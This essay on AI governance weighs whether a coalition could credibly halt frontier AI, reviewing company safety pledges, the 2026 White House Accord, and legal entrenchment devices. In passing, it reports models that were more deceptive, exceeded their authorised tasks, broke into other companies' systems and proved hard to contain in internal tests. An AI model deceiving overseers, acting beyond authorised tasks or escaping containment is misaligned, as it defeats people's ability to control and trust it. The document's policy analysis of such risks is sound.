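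A promise to slow down once AI reaches some future level of capability has the same weakness as the Swedish target, because it postpones the sacrifice. So did Germany's first exit, which let the companies keep earning for two decades. Germany's second exit is the better model for a coalition that must close something profitable, because a cross-party vote set fixed closing dates soon after an event that had frightened the public. But Germany could replace nuclear electricity with coal, gas, wind and imports, while a developer or an army that wants a more capable model may have no substitute for it.

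Of the four bans, only New Zealand's led to a serious military loss, which its government accepted. But the country gave up visits by another state's ships and the protection that came with them, rather than a weapon of its own. (South Africa, which dismantled its own nuclear bombs, is a closer comparison in that respect.) New Zealand's ban did not make any enemy stronger, whereas the United States or China might give the other the lead by halting AI alone. Austria, acting alone, at least removed the risk of an accident at Zwentendorf, even though its neighbours kept their reactors, but a country that halts AI alone is still exposed to the danger from superintelligence built elsewhere.

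## What AI companies did with their own pledges of restraint

People who feared what AI might do founded OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. They promised restraint while their companies were small, and have since had to decide whether to keep those promises at companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Their record is the closest thing to a test of whether a coalition would keep a promise it made before winning power. The test is too harsh in one respect, because a company cannot make its rivals stop, while a government can pass laws that apply to every developer in its country.

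### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI, which started as a nonprofit in 2015, worried in its April 2018 charter that the last stage of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race with no time for precautions. It defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. It wrote that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

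OpenAI promised to give up the race to a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI, which few companies have ever done. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close it is to AGI, and no outsider can declare that the condition has been met. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, is the obvious candidate, and Karpf thought in 2026 that it was winning. OpenAI has kept competing with Anthropic without having to repeal the clause or admit to breaking it.

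OpenAI did change its structure. In 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it set up a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns. In October 2025 it turned that arm into an ordinary share-issuing company with a public mission and dropped the cap. By September 2026 it was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, according to reports that Basu cites. Investors who pay that price would lose a great deal if OpenAI began assisting a rival.

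A more precise promise fared worse. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to spend a fifth of the compute it had secured by then, over the next four years, on a team working on how to control superintelligence. The team broke up in May 2024 after both its leaders resigned, and *Fortune* reported that it had never received the promised share. Because the pledge named an amount, outsiders could see that OpenAI had not kept it.

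### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorts models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous they are and sets the safeguards required at each level. The original policy required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models improved faster than its safeguards, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Other leading developers soon wrote similar policies.

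The policy affected Anthropic's releases. In May 2025 evaluators found that Claude Opus 4 might help novices build biological weapons, and it became the first Anthropic model to need the third level of protection. Anthropic added the protections and launched the model, but *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accused the company of weakening its policy as the launch approached. Anthropic never reached the point at which the policy would have required it to stop training.

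Anthropic widened the exceptions to its promise to pause before dropping the promise. Its 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The October 2024 version also allowed weaker safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without adequate safeguards. OpenAI added a similar exception to its safety framework in April 2025, with conditions such as publicly acknowledging the change. Anthropic removed the promise to pause in version 3.0 of its policy, published in February 2026.

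Version 3.0 replaced the pause with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself against, according to the blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. *Time* magazine reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The critique *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that Anthropic also no longer promises to withhold a potentially unsafe model if someone else has already released one.

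Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that one company's pause would not make the world safer while the others kept developing AI quickly. Anthropic also said that the science of measuring dangerous capabilities was less clear than it had expected, and that the US government had turned against regulation.

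Kaplan's argument is a good one, but competitors were already racing in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge. Defenders of the policy reply that voluntary commitments were partly meant to prepare for regulation. If most developers adopted a safeguard, lawmakers could more easily require it of everyone, and this plan didn't require the commitments to be unbreakable. On this view, Anthropic made a reasonable bet that regulation would follow, but it did not. Outsiders who had taken the pledge as a firm promise concluded that Anthropic had broken it.

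Anthropic also had far more to lose by 2026. Investors valued it at about $4 billion in the spring of 2023 and at $380 billion in the month it dropped the pledge. Competition and money both gave it reason to do so, and it is unclear from the decision which mattered more. Either way, Anthropic could rewrite the pledge that restrained it. Changes needed its own board's approval, and no regulator, court or rival had a say.

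### Google's promise on weapons

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. That June Google published principles that listed applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms. DeepMind's founders had reportedly secured a ban on military use of their technology when they sold the company to Google in 2014.

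Google gave up business to keep its promise. It let its Maven contract lapse and withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles.

In February 2025 Google deleted its list of AI uses it had pledged to avoid. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google executive, explained that countries were competing for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. Google replaced the list with promises of human oversight, due diligence, and respect for widely accepted principles of international law. These promises commit it to very little in advance, because almost any weapons contract can include some oversight.

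Anthropic kept a similar promise in February 2026, the same month it dropped its pledge to pause. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration then told federal agencies to stop using its products. So a company can keep a promise under heavy pressure, but Anthropic was giving up only one customer and could go on building better models for all the others.

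### How companies score on joint promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and others joined later. They promised, for instance, to test models before release and to protect the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 signatories against a detailed rubric, using only what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting weights was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

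A company that guards its weights well may have good reasons not to describe how, so some of those zeros probably reflect secrecy. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for the other commitments, since several of them are promises to publish information.

None of the eight commitments would have made a company stop. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and others joined later, came closer. Each company promised to publish a framework setting out which risks it would consider intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the model's risks below those limits.

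By late 2025 twelve companies had published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ran from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted all its rivals' best practices would have reached only 52 per cent.

These scores are lower than the White House ones partly because the standard is higher. The White House rubric measures whether companies did what they said, while the criteria for the Seoul frameworks measure whether the written plans would satisfy an engineer used to aircraft or nuclear plants. A company can therefore keep its word and still fail the Seoul criteria.

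Neither study could test the promise to stop, since no company has announced that it abandoned a model because of the Seoul limits. Google was late even on an easier part of the commitments, publishing the safety documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after making the model available in March 2025. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google that August of breaching the Seoul commitments, which Google denied.

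### Models that companies held back

Developers have several times delayed a release or restricted who could use a model, at some cost to themselves.

| Model | What the developer did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | Released only a small version in February 2019, for fear of misuse | Full release in November 2019 |
| First Claude (Anthropic) | Held it back in 2022 | Public release in March 2023, after ChatGPT |
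| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Limited it to selected organisations from April 2026 | Public release of Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, in June 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Shelved a release planned for October 2026 | Release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 |

Mythos was unusually good at finding ways to break into software. Anthropic first gave it to organisations that could use it to repair their own systems, and had added another 150 by early June (Fortune, 2026). The restriction seems to have served a purpose, and it ended once Anthropic had a version with safeguards that it was willing to sell.

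OpenAI gave up launching GPT-6.1 Astra in a fiercely competitive autumn, which is the strongest evidence that a company will put its own standards before a launch. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of those standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. Basu reports that OpenAI also put off its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions".

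However, OpenAI acted only after its models had broken into other companies' systems. On 29 September, a day after news that it had shelved a model, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the break-ins. One shelved model is too little evidence to tell whether the new standards reflect a lasting change or a short-lived reaction to a bad summer.

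All four delays were short. Within nine months, each developer had released the same model or one at least comparable. Meanwhile, researchers kept training new models.

### Why holding back a release does not halt development

A developer that withholds a model can still use it to write code, run experiments and help design its successor. Withholding the model reduces the developer's sales, which may eventually leave it with less money for research. But the developer can also train new models on the chips that would have served customers.

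Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

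An internal-only policy would protect the public from some dangers, such as criminals using the model. It would not reduce the danger of losing control of the model, and it might make that danger harder to see, because customers, academics and journalists find faults in released models that the developer missed. Rivals would also learn less, since they could not easily tell whether a company had stopped developing AI or had only stopped selling it and was still advancing quickly in private.

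Anthropic accepted part of this argument in its response to Axios. It said that keeping a model internal does not make the model safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

The clearest case of a company interrupting development itself is OpenAI's pause in training after the Hugging Face break-in. No earlier pledge had required the pause, and OpenAI alone decided when to resume.

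### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, pitched the idea at a state dinner for China's president and then drafted the text, according to reports cited in *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026).

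As Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of checks:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems;
- an internal team to confirm that the controls work;
- an independent external auditor to assess them as well;
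- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes the problems.

These would be useful checks but, like Burnham's guardrails, they set no limit on how fast a company may train larger models.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It creates no new legal requirements, and The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that it states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, objects that companies can still decide the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler, 2026, *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). An auditor can find only that a company has met standards it chose itself. Amodei, who signed the Accord, told reporters it was "a start".

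The accord is voluntary but includes the line "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Five of its six signatories had also signed the 2023 commitments, which were voluntary too.

The Accord got its first deadlines on 3 December, after the companies met a government task force chaired by the director of national intelligence. By the end of the year, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance by that date.

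Because the pledges include dates, anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), and a company that misses a date risks only embarrassment.

### Should Anthropic stop alone?

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The center accused Anthropic of warning the world about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. More than 1,000 people signed within a week.

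Anthropic's general defence is that stopping alone would give the lead to others. Its own history partly supports this, since OpenAI took the consumer market while Anthropic held back the first Claude. In his November essay, Amodei adds that a leading company can move its rivals towards safer practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take an interest in the practice. He concedes that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

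The spread of safety policies after 2023 fits Amodei's account. But companies can copy a retreat too, and the critique of version 3.0 raises the question of why any other developer should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. Every frontier developer can also make the argument against stopping alone. If they all accept it, they all continue, including any that would rather everyone stopped.

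Anthropic has taken some voluntary measures without waiting for its rivals, including starting work with the outside evaluators it promised in September. Amodei describes these measures as first steps towards the legislation he proposes. He hopes to formalise them over time, but until then Anthropic could withdraw them, as it withdrew the pause.

In February Kaplan objected to a pause because competitors would not join in. A pause that bound every developer would meet that objection, and Anthropic did make a conditional offer in June. But Amodei objects to pausing itself, partly because it would delay the benefits of AI, and an agreement among all developers would not resolve that objection.

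## Laws and institutions that bind a coalition after it takes office

Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause because its own board had final authority over that decision. A coalition in government will have final authority over much more, unless someone else can overrule it or remove its leaders. Economists have explained why an ambitious leader might want to give others that power.

### A body that can remove the leader

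Roger Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, modelled leaders who fight over a territory. Whoever rules it collects its revenue, but new rivals keep arriving, and the side with more supporters is likelier to win each battle. Supporters bear the cost of fighting in return for a promised share of the revenue. The logic runs as follows:

1. Once the leader has won, he gains nothing by rewarding people for that battle. He pays them only because he will need them against the next rival.
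2. One supporter adds little to his chances. If the others don't mind, he will cheat that supporter whenever the reward costs more than the help is worth.
3. People foresee this, so only a limited number will join him.
4. Suppose instead that the supporters meet, hear one another's complaints, and would all desert a leader who cheated any of them. Cheating one person is then as dangerous as cheating everyone, so the leader pays, and more people join.

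In Myerson's model, a court is an institution that could bring down the leader who created it. A leader with a court can recruit more support than one without, so he has a selfish reason to create it. Under stricter assumptions about how leaders and followers renegotiate, a leader without a court can't recruit anybody.

In a hypothetical example, power is worth 1,000 to the leader, and he owes each of ten supporters 50. He has a 60 per cent chance of beating the next rival with all ten, 57 per cent with nine, and none if he is alone. If only the supporter he cheats would leave, he saves 50 and loses 30 in expected value, so he cheats. If all ten would leave, he loses 600, which is more than the 500 he would save by cheating all of them.

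People who help a coalition win because it promised to halt AI do their part before the election and can get the halt only afterwards. A party could protect them by letting a council, elected by the members who joined during the campaign, dismiss a leader who weakens the halt. The council would need its own information, the right to meet without the leader's permission, and a way to replace the leader without giving power to the other side. The Labour MPs who disliked Polaris in 1964 had no way to do that.

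A court protects whatever its members care about, and members who come to care more about government jobs may let the leader buy them off. The leader in Myerson's model also behaves well only because he expects another battle. A government with very capable AI might need far fewer officials, soldiers and campaigners, and then their desertion would not threaten it. The council would have to act before that point.

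### England after 1688

Douglass North and Barry Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) makes a related argument about royal debt. England's Stuart kings forced people to lend them money, and in 1672 Charles II stopped paying many of his creditors. The king could also dismiss judges who displeased him. In 1689 Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary, which showed that it could remove a king. After that, the Crown had to go to Parliament regularly for money, and an Act of 1701 stopped the monarch from dismissing judges at will.

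The government's debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate it paid fell from as much as 14 per cent in the early 1690s to about 3 per cent by the 1730s. North and Weingast concluded that the Crown could borrow more because it could no longer default at will.

Other historians doubt that the new institutions did this by themselves. Gregory Clark's *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth* (1996) found no sign that returns on private assets such as land changed after 1688, which suggests property was already safe. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh's *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (2006) found that interest rates on British government debt stayed high and unstable for decades, and moved more with wars than with reforms. David Stasavage's *Partisan Politics and Public Debt* (2007) found that the government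 borrowed more cheaply when the Whigs, the party closest to its creditors, were in control.

If lenders take forty years to trust a new constitution, a rival developer won't trust one within months. A parliament that can block the government protects a promise only while enough of its members want the promise kept. A committee overseeing the halt would therefore need to include people who would lose if the halt ended, such as developers that have already stopped.

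### A guardian stricter than the public

Alesina described the temptation to let prices rise once workers have settled their wages. Kenneth Rogoff showed in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) that the public does better if it hands monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Wage setters know that this person will resist the temptation, so they accept smaller wage rises.

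A banker who hates inflation will respond to an unexpected shock, such as a jump in the price of oil, by allowing more unemployment than most people would choose. Rogoff therefore concluded that the banker should be stricter about inflation than the public is, but should still care about other things.

A coalition could likewise appoint a regulator who fears AI more than the average voter does. Suppose voters would accept a training run with a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, and lobbying leads any official to accept five times the risk she thinks right. An official whose own limit was 0.2 per cent would then accept a 1 per cent risk, as voters wanted. If the lobbying were weaker than expected, she would block runs that voters would have allowed, including some that might have led to new medicines.

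### Legal devices from weakest to strongest

A strict regulator is useful only if the law keeps the government from dismissing or ignoring her. The table ranks seven devices roughly by strength, as they work in the United States, where most of the best-known frontier developers are based.

| Device | Who can undo it | How fast | Where it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president or any successor | One day | Exceptions the president grants |
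| Statute | Congress and the president | Days if they agree, otherwise years | Officials who don't enforce it |
| Yearly funding ban | Congress, by leaving it out of the next budget | Within a year | Private money |
| Independent agency | Congress, or a president who controls appointments | A few years | Friendly or missing members |
| Citizens' right to sue | Congress | About a year in one well-known case | Secret evidence, and plaintiffs who can't show harm |
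| Supermajority or referendum | A larger majority, or the voters | Months | A simple majority may be able to drop the rule |
| Constitutional amendment | Two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states | Under ten months for Prohibition | Definitions left to ordinary law |

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and the results of safety tests. Trump revoked it on the day he took office in January 2025. An executive order also can't exceed the powers that existing laws give the president, so a court might strike down one that stopped all training.

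Statutes are harder to repeal, because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. A halt passed by Congress could easily outlive the majority that passed it. But a president can decline to enforce it. In 2024 Congress banned the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The ban took effect in January 2025, and the next day Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it. He kept extending the instruction until a deal took effect a year later. An AI developer that the armed forces relied on could hope for the same treatment, or for a national security exemption.

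A coalition can bind itself through the budget. Since 1996, for example, Congress has attached the Dickey-Wicker Amendment to the health department's yearly budget, forbidding spending on research that creates or destroys human embryos. The amendment lapses unless Congress renews it, as Congress has done every year under both parties. Removing it would mean a fight over the whole budget. It is also hard for officials to ignore, because spending money that Congress has withheld is illegal.

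The wording of the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, which bars federal funding for research that destroys embryos, left a gap. In 1999 lawyers at the Department of Health and Human Services decided that stem cells were not embryos, so the government could pay for work on cells that privately funded scientists had extracted. A judge froze the funding in 2010, but an appeals court overruled him. Private research was always legal, and in 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion of state money for stem cells.

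A ban on public funding for AI would barely slow the companies, because private investors pay for most frontier AI. It would constrain the coalition more, by denying its ministers the money to secretly build the AI they had banned for everyone else.

**Independent agencies.** Members of an independent agency serve fixed terms, and the president can usually dismiss them only for misconduct or neglect. In March 2025 Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission without alleging either. A government can also stop an agency from acting by leaving seats empty. The Federal Election Commission needs four of its six members to act, and had fewer than four for most of the fifteen months after September 2019.

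If a coalition fears that its successors will leave the agency enforcing the halt without staff, it should write a law that requires developers to get the agency's permission before training a model. With nobody there to grant permission, training would remain illegal. If the law instead relied on the agency to order developers to stop, an agency without staff would leave them free to train.

**Courts.** Congress can let citizens sue when officials fail to apply a law. In 1978 opponents of the Tellico Dam in Tennessee persuaded the Supreme Court to stop the project because it threatened a protected fish, the snail darter. The dam was nearly finished, and a federal agency had spent about $100 million on it. The next year Congress exempted the dam in a spending bill, and the agency completed it.

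American courts also require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury of their own, which is difficult for someone who fears a future catastrophe. Developers that obeyed the halt and lost customers to one that violated it could show injury more easily, so a law could authorize them to sue. The government might still withhold the evidence as secret.

**Larger majorities.** A simple majority can usually repeal a rule that demands a larger one, unless the constitution protects the rule. Britain's Fixed-term Parliaments Act of 2011 required two-thirds of MPs to call an early election. In October 2019 Boris Johnson failed to get them, and the next day the Commons approved the election through a short bill that needed only a simple majority. A simple majority could also have overridden Austria's two-thirds rule on nuclear power at first, but politicians there respected it. California protects laws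 passed by voter initiative more strongly, because legislators can't change them without voters' approval unless the initiative allows it.

**Prohibition.** The Eighteenth Amendment banned the manufacture and sale of "intoxicating liquors" in the United States from January 1920. Senator Morris Sheppard, who helped write it, said in 1930 that the country was as likely to repeal it as a hummingbird was to fly to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. Congress proposed repeal in February 1933, and the states completed ratification that December.

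Prohibition had weakened long before its repeal. Doctors could prescribe whiskey, and enforcement began with about 1,500 federal agents for the whole country. *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991) estimates that drinking fell to about 30 per cent of its earlier level, then recovered to between 60 and 70 per cent. The amendment also left Congress to define "intoxicating", and Congress legalised weak beer months before repeal. By then the Depression had made the jobs and tax revenue from alcohol attractive.

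A ban on AI should be easier to police than a ban on alcohol, because anyone could ferment fruit at home, while frontier training needs large data centres that few companies own. A recession would put much the same pressure on either ban.

### Whom the rule binds

The social theorist Jon Elster once compared constitutions to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He withdrew much of this in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), arguing that people who write constitutions mostly want to bind others, such as their opponents and later generations. Prohibition fits this later view, since many of its supporters did not want to drink themselves.

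A party that opposes AI on principle gives up little by entrenching a ban, so the entrenchment is weak evidence of self-restraint. It can still be useful because rival states and developers also worry about whoever governs next, and a rule that binds successors partly addresses that worry.

A self-binding rule denies the people who write it something they will want later. In May 1791 the members of France's Constituent Assembly barred themselves from sitting in the next legislature, so it began work without any of them. A coalition could similarly bar its ministers from running any state AI project and from sitting on the body that decides when the halt ends.

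### The proposals of 2026

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a ban with no end date on AI that matches or exceeds human thinking across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. It also describes a pause on advanced AI until a new federal regulator has written its rules. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the regulator would be a Department of Artificial Intelligence, and companies would have to send it their plans before development and get its approval before release.

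This design combines a statute with an agency that answers to the president and would decide when the pause ends. A president who disliked the pause could appoint someone to write lax rules quickly, and one who liked it could delay the rules for years. An earlier Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), avoids this problem because its moratorium lasts until Congress passes safeguards.

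The definitions are a bigger weakness. The Sanders-Casar bill also bans systems with "precursor" traits, which Roll Call lists as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. If so, the government would have to withdraw popular products on the first day or decline to enforce part of the law, and if it declined once, developers would expect it to do so again. In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

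According to its sponsors' summary, the bill would forbid a "person or entity" from building superintelligence, but that phrase might not cover the government. American courts normally presume that the word "person" in a statute excludes the government, so the bill would need to name federal agencies explicitly.

*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post, summarises Amodei's principles of November 2026, which would pace development instead. Companies at or near the frontier would assess risks whenever they began to train a new model or use it internally. The government or licensed testers could block releases and internal training. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors do. A developer would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Training or deployment would stop at set capability thresholds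 unless safety had kept up.

The waiting period limits the speed of recursive self-improvement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but that Anthropic has adopted only 14 for itself. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations of models a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. Fourteen days would therefore hardly slow developers that take months over each generation, and would matter only if AI shortened that to weeks.

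METR, a nonprofit that evaluates Anthropic's models, found in November that they were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, The Straits Times reports. The limit, however, controls how often models can improve their successors, but not by how much. During the wait, a developer can keep using the previous model for the same research, and can argue that a new model is not "significantly" better.

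Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" in a race this close. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month, so it took these steps at the risk of disappointing shareholders. But Parekh notes that Amodei calls the steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

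Anthropic's lobbyists had been showing Congress a much weaker draft bill, which *Politico* published in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Developers could pay their own evaluators so long as the payment did not depend on the results, and evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

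Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that the draft bill would be hard to tighten. Evaluators could certify themselves. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a judge, who would owe no deference to it or to the evaluators and would have to weigh the harm to the developer. The department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, and the draft would override state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

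Entrenchment can protect a weak rule as well as a strong one, and here it would have constrained regulators and states more than developers, much as Elster would expect. Anthropic had a reason to want a judge involved, though, because the Trump administration had cut it off from federal business earlier in the year. After the criticism, it said it would revise the clause on state laws. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's November essay, which says that federal law should be mainly a floor, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying federal law should not shield companies from lawsuits. A better test of Anthropic's position will be whether its next draft matches the essay.

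In *Open Democracy* (2020), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes that large assemblies of citizens, chosen by lottery, should make laws. Such an assembly could hold the sole power to lift a halt. Because its members would be chosen by lottery, a government or company could not capture it through appointments. They would also go home afterwards, so they would have no political careers to protect.

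Somebody has to convene a citizens' assembly, choose the experts who brief it and carry out its decision. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron set up a convention of 150 French citizens on climate policy and promised to pass on its proposals "without filter". He immediately rejected three of them, and the government weakened others. Members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how far it had taken account of their proposals. A coalition would have to give its assembly legal power before the assembly met, so that AI training remained illegal until the assembly voted to allow it.

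### Restraint and concentrated power

Every mechanism that stops private developers gives somebody the power to make exceptions. Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, argues that international restraint in particular tends to concentrate power and centralise AI development. The danger is greatest when a regime tries to allow AI safety research, because that research needs capable models and whoever is allowed to do it has a lead over everyone else.

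Carlsmith still favours building the ability to restrain AI, and is more hopeful about regulation within one country, where the state already tells companies what they may do. He thinks it reasonable to forbid companies to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that they have met clear safety standards, as with nuclear power and commercial flight. Anthropic's draft would instead have required the government to prove the danger.

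A coalition that banned frontier training but kept a state laboratory for safety research would be more tempted to break its promise, because it would be close to having the best AI in the country. It could reduce the temptation by putting different people in charge of the laboratory, the inspectors and the security services, and by giving opposition parties access to all three. A ban that included the state would avoid the problem, but it would stop the research that might one day make it safe to lift the ban.

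### Bans that nobody can lift and pauses that collapse

Some critics fear that a temporary halt would become permanent. Scientists agreed to pause some research on recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed it under safety guidelines within two years, but many countries' bans on human cloning show no sign of ending. An AI halt could last indefinitely without anyone intending it if the law required proof of safety, because nobody knows how to prove that a capable model isn't hiding its aims. A longer halt would also lead to a bigger jump in capability when it ended, which would make governments more reluctant to end it.

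The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, opposes the Sanders-Casar bill on similar grounds. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that a pause of several years may be necessary but rejects a permanent ban by one country alone. A coalition could meet this objection by making the halt hard to lift early while requiring a vote every few years on whether the conditions for ending it have been met.

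Others worry more about a halt that is too easy to lift. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) argues that a moratorium passed by Congress with broad public support would probably be good even if enforcement began weakly, because it would show other countries how seriously Americans took the danger. He thinks a pause by executive order would be bad if the next president was likely to overturn it, enforcement was patchy, and work on chips and training methods continued. Karnofsky, whose wife is Anthropic's president, says he holds both views with little confidence.

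Such a pause could do harm because everything except the largest training runs would continue. If better chips and methods halved the cost of a given run each year, a developer that resumed after two years could do a run four times as large for the same money. Karnofsky also expects the most cautious developers to obey a rule with loopholes while the least cautious evade it, and the public to conclude that the advocates had raised a false alarm.

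Strong laws are slow to pass. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared lawmakers to Treebeard, the giant in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes all day to say hello. In September, even the legislators behind three state AI laws asked companies to agree among themselves on the pace of AI development, because AI was likely to move faster than governments (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). Such an agreement might raise problems under competition law.

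A new government may therefore have to start with an executive order. It could limit the damage that worries Karnofsky by introducing a replacement bill on the same day, and by covering new data centres as well as training runs.

### Escape clauses

A coalition may have good reasons to end a halt early, so a sensible law includes an escape clause that sets out when and how it can do so. The clause makes the promise less credible, because a government can claim that the conditions have been met when they haven't.

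Suppose a halt has a clause that ends it in an emergency, and the chance of a genuine emergency is 5 per cent a year. If the clause is used only for genuine emergencies, the halt has a 77 per cent chance of lasting five years. If the leader alone may declare an emergency, and there is a further 15 per cent chance each year of a false declaration, the chance of lasting five years falls to 33 per cent. If an independent panel has to agree, and this cuts the chance of a false declaration to 3 per cent a year, it is 66 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that who may use the clause can matter more than whether there is one.

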